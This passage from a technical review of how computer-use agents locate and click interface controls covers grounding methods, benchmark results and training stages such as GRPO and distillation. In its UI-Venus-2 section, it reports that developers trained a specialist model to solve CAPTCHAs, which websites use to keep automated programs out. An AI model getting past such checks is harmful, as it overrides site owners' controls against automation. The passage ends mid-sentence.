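The researchers compared this with a model of the same size that they trained on the same data to write coordinates. The difference was small on ScreenSpot (88.3% against 85.1%) but much larger on ScreenSpot-Pro (40.7% against 15.6%). In another experiment, they froze the underlying model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and trained only the added parts, which raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score from 1.6% to 22.9%. The frozen model's vectors must therefore already have held a good deal of information about which control was which, and the model mainly lacked a way to turn that information into a position.

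Because the scores cover the whole screen, they also provide several candidates without extra computation. A second, smaller VLM can check these one at a time by looking at the screenshot with the candidate circled in red and judging whether it fits the instruction. This check raised the 7B model from 40.7% to 44.2%.

Giving each token that overlaps a control an equal share of the target score can lead to missed clicks. The gear overlaps four visual tokens, but only one has its centre on the icon, so a system that clicked the centre of the highest-scoring token could match the training targets exactly and still miss. *V2P* (2026) instead makes the target scores peak at the centre of the control and fall off towards its edges, over a distance that depends on the control's size. It also trains the model to suppress scores on the background. V2P reached 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

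A single score per token still cannot separate the gear from whatever else is in the same 32-pixel square. *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) instead predicts a score for every pixel, or 1,024 per visual token. A small decoder combines the image encoder's vectors with the language model's, adjusts them according to the instruction, and outputs a mask, a map of where a click would work. The training labels are the same rectangles as before, filled in.

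The loss is half binary cross-entropy, which judges each pixel separately, and half Dice loss, which measures overlap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_k P_k Y_k}{\sum_k P_k + \sum_k Y_k}$$

$P_k$ is the predicted score of pixel $k$, and $Y_k$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside. The gear covers 576 of the screenshot's two million pixels, so an empty mask would classify about 99.97% of them correctly, but its Dice loss would be 1, the worst possible value. To get a click, Seg2Click keeps the pixels that score at least 0.5, finds the largest connected patch and clicks its centre. Averaging over all the patches could put the click in the empty space between two of them.

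The largest version, with nine billion parameters, scored 92.1% on ScreenSpot and 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Wang and Huang also compared methods on the same small base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Seg2Click made 24 more correct clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro than a version trained to write coordinates, and 77 more than their reproduction of GUI-Actor. Writing coordinates therefore beat scoring visual tokens by 53 clicks, about three percentage points, which reverses the original GUI-Actor result. The most likely explanation is the base model, since Qwen2-VL could barely place a click before this training, while newer Qwen models write usable coordinates without it.

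Two systems from 2026, GUI-Decisions and GUI-Swift, still give coordinates as numbers but do not write them digit by digit. Tian and colleagues describe an input that ends with a fixed set of answer slots (131 in GUI-Swift), all of which the model fills in one pass. Some slots give probabilities over coordinate bins, which are strips of equal width across the screen. The system then adjusts the position using the probabilities of neighbouring bins. For example, if two adjacent bins get 0.6 and 0.4, the click can go between their centres, nearer the first. The number of bins is fixed, so each covers more pixels on a larger screen.

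### Zooming in

A harness can help a model find small controls by cropping the screenshot and running the model again. Li and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with OS-Atlas-7B, which scored 18.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro without cropping. The score rose to 31.0% when they cut the screen into quarters three times, each time keeping the quarter that contained the model's prediction. A single crop around the first prediction gave 40.2%.

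A larger crop is more likely to contain the target, but the model may locate it less accurately. OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy was 25.1% with 512-pixel crops and 40.2% with 1024-pixel crops, because a small crop can leave out the target or the context that identifies it. Tian and colleagues measured the two effects separately on ScreenSpot-Pro. They cropped around the first click of one of their models, doubled the size of the crop and had Qwen3.6-35B write the final coordinates. A 1024-pixel crop contained the centre of the target in 88.9% of cases, and the second model hit 82.4% of those, for 73.2% overall. With 1536 pixels the figures were 92.2% and 80.6%, for 74.3% overall. The second model cannot recover the 8 to 11% of targets outside the crop.

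Li and colleagues give an example in which the instruction was to delete a file on a screen with several windows. The first guess was a tab in a background code editor, and the crop around it did not include the file manager. Their method, ScreenSeekeR, uses GPT-4o to suggest where the control is likely to be and which controls usually sit beside it, before the grounding model searches for it. This raised the score to 48.1%. GPT-4o alone placed only 0.8% of clicks correctly, so predicting the general location of a control is a separate ability from pointing to it precisely. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) instead trained a model to narrow its focus step by step and reached 52.8% with only 18,500 examples.

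Each extra look at the screen takes time. In tests by Lin, Shen and colleagues (*What Happens Before Decoding?*, 2026), two recent zooming methods built on Qwen3-VL-8B took 9.0 and 11.2 seconds per item on ScreenSpot-Pro.

### When the model settles on a target

Lin and colleagues asked where in the computation grounding goes wrong. A language model first processes the whole input in one pass, the prefill, and then writes its answer token by token, which is called decoding. At each step they recorded how much attention the latest token paid to each visual token, averaged over all layers. With $a_t(i)$ as the share of visual token $i$ at step $t$ and $p_i$ as its position on the screen, they computed the centre of attention and its spread:

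$$\mu_t = \sum_i a_t(i)\,p_i, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \sum_i a_t(i)\,\lVert p_i - \mu_t\rVert^2$$

At the end of the prefill, attention was spread widely among several plausible controls. The spread dropped sharply at the first decoding step and stayed low. The centre of attention settled near the target when the final click was correct. When the click was wrong, the centre moved somewhat closer to the target at the first step but stayed well away from it. The pattern was the same in two models on three tests. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model has in effect picked its target before it starts writing, and that the digits only refine a position within the chosen region.

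Attention is indirect evidence for this. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a region can attract attention without being the target, and attention would be expected to lie far from the target when the click does too. Their intervention, Re-Prefill, is more informative. It requires no further training and runs a second pass over the input before the model generates any output, with the results of the first pass placed in front. Re-Prefill raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 65.8% to 70.1%, with one zoom step in both cases. Three other models gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points.

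Nearly all of Re-Prefill's benefit came from running a second pass. The method passes on only the visual tokens that received high attention in the first pass, but this selection contributed little: passing on all visual tokens gave 69.4%, and a random selection gave 69.1%. One plausible reason the second pass helps is that these models place the screenshot before the instruction, so the screenshot's vectors can draw on the instruction only in the second pass, where a processed copy of the instruction comes first.

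The gains were smaller when the difficulty lay more in the instructions than in the screens. The same model improved by one point on UI-Vision, a test that includes instructions describing a control by its function or position. If the model has settled on the target before it generates the first digit of the coordinates, a system can also read the position from the prefill and lose little by not generating the coordinates.

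### PixelOne

PixelOne is the most developed attempt to use a slow model to train a fast one to find controls. Tian and colleagues first train the slow model, the teacher, to search the screen by zooming. They then use it to train the fast model, the student, to find the target in one pass.

The teacher starts from VideoJEV, a model for questions about video that scores a given list of options instead of writing an answer. Its score for option $c$ is

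$$a_c = \alpha\,\frac{(W_k h_c)\cdot(W_q q)}{\lVert W_k h_c\rVert\,\lVert W_q q\rVert} + b$$

where $h_c$ is the vector at the end of the option, $q$ is the vector after the whole list, $W_k$ and $W_q$ are learned matrices, and $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants. The fraction is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.

For a click, the options are rows and columns. In the first round, the teacher lays a four-by-four grid over the screenshot. The gear is in the second row and third column. The teacher scores each cell by multiplying its row and column probabilities, and keeps the best two. In the second round, it crops and enlarges each of these cells, lays an eight-by-eight grid over each crop, and judges whether the target is visible there. It scores each new cell by multiplying its row, column and visibility probabilities by the score of the cell it came from. The teacher repeats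 this in a third round, then clicks the centre of the best cell.

On a 1920 by 1080 screen the final cells are roughly 12 by 6 pixels, small enough for the gear. After one round the 4B teacher chose the right cell for 68% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets, but clicking the centre of that cell hit only 1.2% of them. After three rounds, clicking the centre hit 55.2%. The whole search takes five image encodings, three passes through the language model and an average of 2.4 seconds.

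The student starts with the teacher's parameters and uses the same scoring formula, but its options are the visual tokens of the full screenshot at its original resolution. It selects the highest-scoring token, and a second small network, the pixel head, scores the 1,024 pixels inside that token. The student clicks the highest-scoring pixel.

One of the student's two training signals comes from the teacher's search. Tian and colleagues spread the score of each final cell over its area to make a probability map, then train the student to match it. They do this only when the teacher's click was right, and only for the regions the teacher examined, since the search gives no evidence about the others. Matching the map worked better than copying the teacher's click, with the 4B model scoring 45.0% rather than 42.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

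The other signal is the correct rectangle. For the tokens, the loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability on tokens that overlap the rectangle. The same loss on pixels could be low even when the system clicks outside the rectangle. If ten pixels inside the gear each have a probability of 0.09 and one pixel outside has 0.10, the gear has 90% of the probability and the loss is only $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$. But the system clicks the most probable pixel, which is the one outside.

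PixelOne's pixel loss therefore ranks instead of adding up. For a correct pixel $k$ with raw score $z_k$, it is

$$\ell_k = \log\left(1 + \sum_{v\ \text{wrong}} e^{z_v - z_k}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the wrong pixels in the same token. The term $e^{z_v - z_k}$ equals the ratio of the two probabilities, here $0.10/0.09 \approx 1.11$. The loss is $\log 2.11 \approx 0.75$, about seven times the earlier figure. It also provides a simple guarantee. If $\ell_k$ is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for any correct pixel, the sum is below 1, so every wrong pixel must score lower than $k$ and the click lands inside the rectangle.

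To isolate the effect of the loss, Tian and colleagues trained two pixel heads with token selection fixed, one with the additive loss and one with the ranking loss. The probability inside the rectangle was nearly the same (77.4% with the additive loss and 76.8% with the ranking loss), but the ranking loss gave 4.1 points more accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. The final version applies the ranking loss to the highest-scoring 20% of the correct pixels, which worked better than using only the best one or all of them.

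The teacher helped the 4B student more than the 35B student. Starting from the teacher's parameters added 8.0 points to the 4B student's mean accuracy, and matching the teacher's maps added another 4.2, compared with gains of 2.7 and 0.8 for the 35B student. These figures come from single training runs on about 21,600 targets. The "Pro" versions then trained every parameter on 500,000 targets. Their full-attention layers also let each token draw on later ones, so image vectors can take in an instruction that follows them. The 4B Pro version reached a mean accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 74.2% for a 4B version trained on 200,000 targets with a frozen image encoder. Because these two versions differ in several ways, the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

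### Accuracy and speed side by side

Tian and colleagues ran PixelOne and its competitors on the same hardware and timed each from receiving the screenshot to producing a click. The mean gives the four tests equal weight. "35B-A3B" means 35 billion parameters, of which about three billion are active for any one token.

| Model | How it gives the click | ScreenSpot | V2 | Pro | OSWorld-G | Mean accuracy | Seconds |
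|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Writes coordinates | 93.3 | 96.2 | 72.0 | 78.2 | 84.96 | 0.58 |
| PixelOne-Pro-35B-A3B | Token, then pixel | 91.7 | 94.5 | 72.0 | 76.9 | 83.77 | 0.43 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Writes coordinates | 91.7 | 94.0 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 81.33 | 1.09 |
| PixelOne-Pro-4B | Token, then pixel | 90.3 | 92.9 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 80.62 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Writes coordinates | 91.5 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 80.41 | 2.32 |
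| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | Writes coordinates | 90.7 | 93.2 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 79.21 | 1.00 |
| Seg2Click-9B | Mask | 92.1 | 94.4 | 55.3 | 59.8 | 75.43 | 0.35 |
| V2P-7B | Scores visual tokens | 90.5 | 92.6 | 52.3 | 58.0 | 73.36 | 2.49 |
| GUI-Swift-4B | Coordinate bins | 86.2 | 89.0 | 29.2 | 45.9 | 62.59 | 0.12 |
| GUI-Decisions-31B | Coordinate bins | 86.6 | 88.7 | 12.0 | 33.9 | 55.31 | 0.14 |
| GUI-Decisions-2B | Coordinate bins | 77.0 | 79.2 | 14.0 | 28.2 | 49.59 | 0.08 |

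UI-Venus-2, which its developers trained to operate interfaces, has the highest mean, and it writes its coordinates as text. It makes 21 more correct clicks than PixelOne-Pro on ScreenSpot, 22 more on ScreenSpot-V2 and 7 more on OSWorld-G. The two tie on ScreenSpot-Pro, with 1,139 hits out of 1,581. Qwen3.6, which Tian and colleagues used as Alibaba released it, without adapting it to interfaces, comes within five points of the top. Current models can clearly be accurate when they write coordinates as text.

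A single pass is faster than writing out an answer, and the time saved depends on the answer's length. UI-Venus-2 needs about 11 passes through the language model per click, GUI-Owl about 35 and Qwen3.6 about 37. On large screenshots, though, processing the image takes most of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, PixelOne-Pro-35B averaged 0.85 seconds and UI-Venus-2 0.90. Zooming in can still improve accuracy, but it takes longer. When Qwen3.6 took a second look at a crop around PixelOne-Pro-35B's click, the mean score rose to 85.9%, above UI-Venus-2, at 3.3 seconds per target. The same method with 4B models lowered the score, because the model taking the second look was worse than the one that made the first click.

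GUI-Decisions-2B hits 77% of the targets on ScreenSpot and 14% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Its code shrinks each screenshot to about one megapixel before the model runs. This reduces a 24-pixel gear icon to about 17 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen, which has about two megapixels. On a 3840 by 2160 screen without display scaling, the icon shrinks to about 8 pixels, a quarter of the width of a Qwen3-VL visual token. The larger GUI-Decisions-31B did no better on ScreenSpot-Pro, scoring 12%. It has 15 times as many parameters but a budget of only 280 visual tokens, so each token covers about 86 by 86 pixels of the smaller screen.

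GUI-Swift-4B allows a closer comparison because its developer built it on GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, which writes coordinates and accepts up to 9,800 visual tokens. GUI-Swift scored 4.5 points lower than GUI-Owl on ScreenSpot and 37 points lower on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the targets are smaller. The larger loss on small targets is consistent with missing detail and wide bins being the cause.

Resolution explains only part of the drop. PixelOne-Pro-4B never shrinks a screenshot and still scores 22 points lower on ScreenSpot-Pro than on ScreenSpot. Specialist software is crowded and full of unlabelled icons, which are hard to identify at any size. If GUI-Decisions-2B lost a similar amount for this reason, that would account for about a third of its 63-point drop. The rest would come from shrinking, coarse bins and a training set of only 7,000 examples, but the table does not show how much each contributed.

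### What one screenshot cannot show

Grounding tests supply the instruction for each click, whereas an agent has to work out each instruction itself and then notice whether the click had the intended effect. Li and colleagues left planning and execution out of ScreenSpot-Pro to avoid legal risk from the licences of the professional programs it covers.

The gap between click accuracy and task completion can be very wide. GUI-Actor-7B scored 88.3% on ScreenSpot, but when it placed the clicks for an agent in which GPT-4o decided what to do, the agent completed only six of 49 Windows tasks from OSWorld (12.2%). Two other grounding systems completed five each, and Aguvis-7B, which writes coordinates, completed two. In 2024, when models missed most of their clicks, Cheng and colleagues found that better grounding went with better results on three agent tests. Such tasks require accurate clicking,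 but an agent that clicks accurately can still fail at planning.

Errors also add up over a task. If each click had an independent 72% chance of success, ten in a row would succeed less than 4% of the time, and at 93% about half the time. Real agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because misses cluster on difficult controls and an agent that sees an unchanged screen can try again. A test with one click per screenshot leaves out these retries and any damage a wrong click may have done.

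A single target rectangle can also exclude valid clicks. *GUI-Actor* gives the example of the instruction "check shopping cart" on a page where both a cart icon and the words "shopping cart" were clickable, but the test accepted only the icon. Each item also shows an interface in only one state and one design, so the score doesn't show whether the model would still find the control under another theme. A later test, GUI-Perturbed, examines this.

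All misses also count the same, whatever their consequences. A click three pixels to the left of the gear may land on an empty part of the toolbar and do nothing, but if a delete button is there instead, the click can delete a mail folder.

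## How the parts are trained to read and operate interfaces

Most of the models that place clicks accurately started as general VLMs, which their developers then trained on interfaces. The usual order is to learn to read screens, then to find controls, then to imitate recorded tasks, and finally to practise and learn from the results. Until the practice begins, every stage uses the next-token loss of a language model, with images added to the input. Training lowers

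$$-\sum_t m_t \log p(w_t \mid \text{images}, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for the tokens that the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest, such as the user's instruction. The stages differ in what the target tokens are: a caption, the markup of a web page, a pair of coordinates or the next action in a task.

### General pre-training

General pre-training teaches a model to predict the text that accompanies images of every kind. Qwen3-VL's main phase used about two trillion tokens. GIT2, a captioning model from 2022, was trained on 12.9 billion image-caption pairs. No collection of screenshots comes close to that size.

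In *Pix2Struct*, Lee, Joshi and colleagues (2022) pre-trained a model on 80 million screenshots of web pages and compared it with GIT2. GIT2 scored much higher at captioning photographs that contain writing (145.0 against 95.5). The screenshot model was slightly better at answering questions about book covers (71.3% against 70.3%), although it was trained on less than a hundredth as many images.

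### Learning to read a page

Pix2Struct, the screenshot model, has an image encoder and a text decoder, which writes text using the encoder's vectors. Each training example starts from a web page's HTML and a screenshot of 1024 by 1024 pixels. A program reduces the HTML to a tree containing only the visible text and the names and descriptions of images. It picks one branch of this tree, draws a box around the matching area of the screenshot and covers half of the text there. The model receives only this marked screenshot and has to write out the whole branch, including the hidden words.

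On a webmail page, for example, the folder list might show "Inbox" and "Sent" with a covered strip between them. The model has to read the text to write "Inbox" and know what usually appears in such a list to write "Drafts" for the strip.

The smaller version has 282 million parameters. It was first trained for 30,000 steps to transcribe book text in random fonts and colours. Lee and colleagues found that skipping this warm-up made training slow and unstable. The main training then ran for 270,000 steps of 2,048 examples, covering each page about seven times on average.

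The larger version, with 1.3 billion parameters, then picked the correct app component 94.2% of the time when given a phrase describing it. The best earlier system reached 90.8%, although it also received the app's internal list of controls.

### From reading to acting

*From Pixels to UI Actions* trained the 282-million-parameter model to operate web pages, producing Pix2Act. The harness draws the instruction and the mouse pointer onto the screenshot, and the model writes an action as text. For MiniWoB++, the action's coordinates refer to a grid of 32 by 32 cells. This grid is fine enough for pages of 160 by 210 pixels, but on a screen 1920 pixels wide each cell would be 60 pixels across, more than twice the width of Thunderbird's gear icon.

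The first round of training was behavioural cloning. The researchers started from about 1.3 million human demonstrations of 59 tasks, of which roughly a million survived filtering and conversion. They trained one copy from Pix2Struct's parameters and another from random ones:

| Test (score out of 100) | Random start | Pix2Struct start |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++, 59 tasks | 17.1 | 66.5 |
| WebShop | 1.1 | 46.7 |
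| Nine MiniWoB++ tasks left out of training | 7.6 | 28.3 |

The comparison shows that pre-training mattered a great deal. It can't show whether screenshots were better training material than ordinary captioned images would have been, because the alternative was no pre-training.

The second round used the fact that a MiniWoB++ page can be reset and replayed exactly. A search program tries an action, sees what happens, goes back and tries another. On each screen $s$ it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

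$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + n(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average reward that has followed this action so far, $p$ is the probability the model gives it, $N$ is the number of visits to the screen, and $n$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term favours actions to which the model gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly it does so.

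The researchers trained the model to imitate the successful runs, then repeated the search with the improved model. They collected 826,000 episodes in all. The model's score rose from 66.5 to 93.1 after the first round and to 96.2 after the second. Human crowdworkers scored 94.3.

The strongest agent with access to the DOM, CC-Net, scored 96.3, about the same as Pix2Act. CC-Net also used screenshots, but its developers had reported a 75% drop in performance when they removed the DOM. With behavioural cloning alone, Pix2Act scored 66.5 and CC-Net 38.7. The comparison of final scores covers only 59 of the benchmark's 104 tasks and excludes those that need scrolling or copying text. On WebShop, WebGUM, which read the HTML and chose from shop-specific actions, still did better than Pix2Act.

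### Reading, pointing and imitating at larger scale

*UI-TARS* (2025) describes how ByteDance trained Qwen2-VL, a general model, in the same stages on about 50 billion tokens of interface data. Programs crawled websites, apps and operating systems, saving screenshots along with each element's type, text and bounding box. The researchers used this data to build several exercises in reading interfaces. In one, the model describes every visible element, including its function. In another, it compares two successive screenshots and decides whether a click or keystroke came between them. Some pairs differ only because of an animation or a refresh, so a change on the screen doesn't prove that someone acted.

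In grounding, a model learns to predict the centre of an element's rectangle from a screenshot and a description, such as a red "Submit" button in the top-right corner. This data is easy to collect because the software that draws a page already has the rectangles. The public datasets ByteDance used contain about 18.4 million elements, of which 14.8 million come from websites, 2.5 million from phones and 1.1 million from desktops. The company did not disclose the size of its own collection.

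Recorded tasks are much scarcer. The public datasets supplied 151,400 action traces, about 145,000 of them from phones and none from desktops. ByteDance therefore had annotators carry out tasks on PCs while a tool recorded them. These traces average 14.9 steps, compared with 7.1 for the public web traces. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the most recent screenshots, and the earlier reasoning and actions, and learns to predict the next reasoning and action.

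People who record tasks don't write down their reasoning, so ByteDance generated it to train UI-TARS. One method showed a VLM the correct action and asked it to write a thought leading to that action, but such a thought may only justify the action after the fact. Another method had an early version of UI-TARS propose several thoughts and actions without seeing the answer, and kept a thought only if it led to the correct action. ByteDance also collected 6 million illustrated software tutorials by filtering two general web datasets. The tutorials average 510 text tokens and 3.3 images each.

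On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating interface elements, the seven-billion-parameter UI-TARS scored 35.7%, against 1.6% for Qwen2-VL, the model it started from. Reading improved far less, from 73.3 to 79.7 on VisualWebBench, a test of web page understanding, and from 84.9 to 87.7 on questions about phone screens. Qwen2-VL could evidently read a screen already, and its main weakness was locating elements. It may have had some of that ability too, since GUI-Actor reached 22.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro without changing the same base model.

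### Task sequences from video

YouTube tutorials that show someone using software could make up for the shortage of traces. *Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned them into training data automatically. A small classifier used the titles, descriptions and keywords of 500 million videos to pick out about 20 million that seemed to show software in use. A second model scored the first minute of each for relevance, clarity and picture quality, which left 4.16 million videos with some 300,000 hours of footage.

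Google's Gemini 3 Pro then divided the videos into tasks and listed each action with its time and a description. The compressed video was too coarse to show exactly where a click fell, so the pipeline took three sharp frames, half a second apart, from the original video and had Gemini locate the target in them. The pipeline produced 12.7 million task sequences with 124.5 million screenshots from more than 1,500 applications and websites.

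A manual check of 200 actions found that over 95% of the positions were accurate. The sequences average 9.7 steps, so if accuracy were exactly 95% and errors were independent, about four in ten sequences would contain at least one wrong position.

The researchers continued the training of two general models for about 200 billion tokens, with a loss that adds three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ground}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}$$

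All three parts use the next-token loss described at the start of this section. The first trains the model to locate an element, the second to choose an action from a single screenshot, and the third to predict the actions in a whole sequence. The models then trained for a further 15 billion tokens on cleaner, public datasets. For MiMo-VL-7B, a general model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, Xiong and colleagues removed one training ingredient at a time. In AndroidWorld, the second test here, agents complete whole tasks on a phone.

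| Training of MiMo-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 41.2 | 16.4 |
| Clean data only | 49.3 | 23.3 |
| Video data only | 28.2 | 6.0 |
| Both, without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ground}}$ | 49.8 | 28.4 |
| Both, without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}$ | 54.6 | 24.1 |
| Both | 56.9 | 31.9 |

Training on video alone made the model worse, and the 200 billion tokens of machine-labelled video data helped only when followed by training on a much smaller clean set. Leaving out whole sequences barely lowered scores on single clicks but lowered them by almost eight points on phone tasks. On desktops, the video data raised the share of OSWorld tasks the agent completed only from 10.4% to 12.3%.

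### Learning from mistakes and rewards

Recorded demonstrations rarely show a mistake being repaired, because annotators are paid to get things right. To supply such examples, ByteDance let UI-TARS attempt tasks on hundreds of virtual PCs and had annotators mark the first wrong step, then write both the correct step and the step that should follow the error. If the agent had closed a web page instead of bookmarking it, for example, the step after the error would be to reopen the page.

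The wrong steps are useful too. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), training lowers

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a')}{\pi_0(a')} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right)$$

where $a'$ is the corrected action, $a$ the wrong one, $\pi_0$ the model before this phase and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the correction, or lowers that of the mistake, relative to where it started.

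DPO needs a person to supply the correction. Grounding allows something simpler, because a program can check any click. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) gives the usual reward, which applies the test behind point-in-box accuracy to a single click $(\hat x, \hat y)$ and its target rectangle $B$:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\left[(\hat x, \hat y) \in B\right]$$

The click reward gives all 299 correct points on the gear the same credit, unlike the next-token loss. Training normally adds a smaller reward for output in the right format.

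The common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns credit according to how it compares with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}, \qquad J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\!\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \rho'_i A_i\right)$$

$G$ is the number of answers, $\bar R$ their average reward and $s$ the standard deviation. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability when the model produced it, and $\rho'_i$ is the same ratio limited to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Training increases $J$. The limit removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in one round, which keeps a few lucky clicks from changing the model too much.

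Suppose the model clicks eight times and three clicks hit the gear. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each hit gets a credit of +1.29 and each miss −0.77. If all eight hit or all eight miss, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the item. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) reduces the number of such items by having the model try each one eight times in advance and dropping those it gets right more than 75% of the time.

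Others change the reward itself. *GUI-G²* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no reward with a bell curve, so that among several misses, the nearest earns the most. *WinDOM* (2026) uses a similar curve so that when most clicks already land inside the rectangle, those nearer the centre still earn more and the credits don't vanish. But *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) found that graded rewards of this kind performed about the same as the yes-or-no reward, and kept the simpler one. Groups that mix hits and misses may provide enough signal without grading, at least when supervised training has already made the model fairly accurate.

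### Combining specialists in UI-Venus-2

Rewards for whole tasks are harder to obtain than rewards for clicks. In offline reinforcement learning, the model proposes a single action for a recorded screen and a program scores it, while in online reinforcement learning the model operates a live application. In *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the online stage added 14.5 percentage points to the smallest model's success rate on AndroidWorld.

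The Venus team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, describes the next generation in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). The team started with two general models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B. In the first stage, it trained them on recorded tasks in more than 170 mobile apps, on websites from over 4,000 domains, and on desktop systems. A research program listed each application's functions from its documentation and user discussions, so that generated tasks would require only functions the software had.

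Verifying such tasks requires evidence from more than the last screen. For a request to post a message in a group, the verifier looks for evidence that the agent entered the right group, filled in the title and text, and saw the post published. If the agent completes only the first two steps, the run counts as partial, and the team can repair or continue it. Grounding examples came from generated web pages, where a program tests nine points on each target to confirm that nothing covers it.

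In the second stage, the team trained separate specialists with offline reinforcement learning for grounding, phones, websites, desktops and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out. CAPTCHAs had been stalling the collection of data. The third stage merges the specialists into one model. This student model writes its own answer to a task, and the specialist for that domain, the teacher, scores each token $y_t$ of it:

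$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, z^*, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the task and screenshot, and $y_{<t}$ is the student's output so far. The result is positive where the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student did. Only the teacher receives $z^*$, a hint about the correct type of action.

An answer may contain a hundred tokens of reasoning and a dozen of action, but only the action changes the screen, so the team adjusts how much each token counts in training. If the student's whole action is right, its action tokens need no correction. If the student correctly chose to click but picked the wrong place, training concentrates on the action. If it chose to scroll when it should have clicked, training corrects the word "scroll" and ignores the numbers after it, which don't apply to a click.

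### Does an interface need its own image encoder?

All of this training usually builds on an image encoder that learned from captions. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *DAVE*, argue that such encoders lose the fine spatial detail that documents and web pages depend on, and they built one for these images. Its first stage needs no labels. It hides some patches of a page, and the network reconstructs them from the rest, lowering

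$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat x_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true pixels and $\hat x_i$ the reconstruction. The standard recipe first rescales every patch by the spread of its own pixel values. That made training unstable on pages, which vary much less from patch to patch than photographs, so Huang and colleagues used the raw pixels. This allowed them to train on 20 million images, half PDF pages and half web screenshots.

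DAVE's second training stage used about 2 million labelled examples of reading text, transcribing tables and charts, and locating elements. An encoder trained with a single language model adapts to it and does worse with others. Three copies of DAVE were therefore trained, each with a different language model, and merged by making each parameter a weighted sum of its three versions. DAVE places its vectors next to those of an unchanged SigLIP 2, which contributes general knowledge of images.

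In one comparison of vision encoders, each encoder was frozen and attached to a language model, and the rest of the system was trained. On ScreenSpot-V2, the models drew a rectangle, which counted as correct if it contained the target's centre. With Llama-3.2-3B as the language model, accuracy was 40.7% for SigLIP 2 and 64.5% for DAVE, a specialised encoder. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, it was 81.4% and 82.9%, so DAVE's advantage nearly disappeared.

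SigLIP 2 averaged 54.4 on three web tests and DAVE averaged 68.2. When Huang and colleagues trained SigLIP 2 on the same labelled examples as DAVE, it reached 65.2, so training the general encoder on interface data produced nearly four fifths of the gain. DAVE's clearest advantage was in choosing actions on recorded web tasks, where it got 26.1% of steps right with the Llama model, against 17.3% for SigLIP 2.

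Otmazgin, Nahum and colleagues (2026), in *Masking by Design*, started from SigLIP 2 instead of training a new encoder. Their corpus has 136,277 pages from their employer, Wix, a website-building company whose pages label every component in the same way. Training again hides patches, but the network predicts the vector that an unchanged copy of SigLIP 2 computes for each hidden patch, not the patch's pixels.

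Randomly placed mask blocks hide more than half of the area of ordinary text but only 8% of the area of "hamburger" icons (the three short lines that open a menu), so small controls contribute little to training. Otmazgin and colleagues introduced a new way to place the mask, using the DOM to hide 50% to 70% of every component, whatever its size.

They then trained a simple classifier on the frozen vectors to sort components into twelve types. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels and here gives each type equal weight, rose from 61.5 to 66.0. Masking random blocks of similar size had already raised it to 64.6, so mask placement accounts for 1.3 points (calculated from unrounded scores). Giving each type equal weight in the loss while keeping random blocks added 2.0 points, and combining equal weighting with the new mask placement added 3.7. The gains from placement were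 mainly in menus, headers and login bars, which random masks tend to miss. Nobody has yet tested whether these gains lead to better clicks, and both the training and the test used pages from one platform.

*GUI-JEPA* (2026) reports that an encoder trained on 189,000 phone and desktop screenshots performed only about as well as DINOv3, Meta's general image encoder, on a coarse localization test.

Developers usually start from a general encoder and continue training it. Xiong and colleagues trained theirs at about a third of the language model's initial learning rate. According to *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026), the strongest encoders in use for turning screenshots into code are those of large general models, even though they reproduce fine structure poorly. There is a good case for adding interface images to an encoder's training, but a weak one for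 a separate encoder, particularly for developers who already have a strong language model.

### How much interface training adds to a strong general model

General models keep improving at pointing, and Qwen3.6 now hits 60% or more of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro with no further training. Interface training has had less room to help with each generation:

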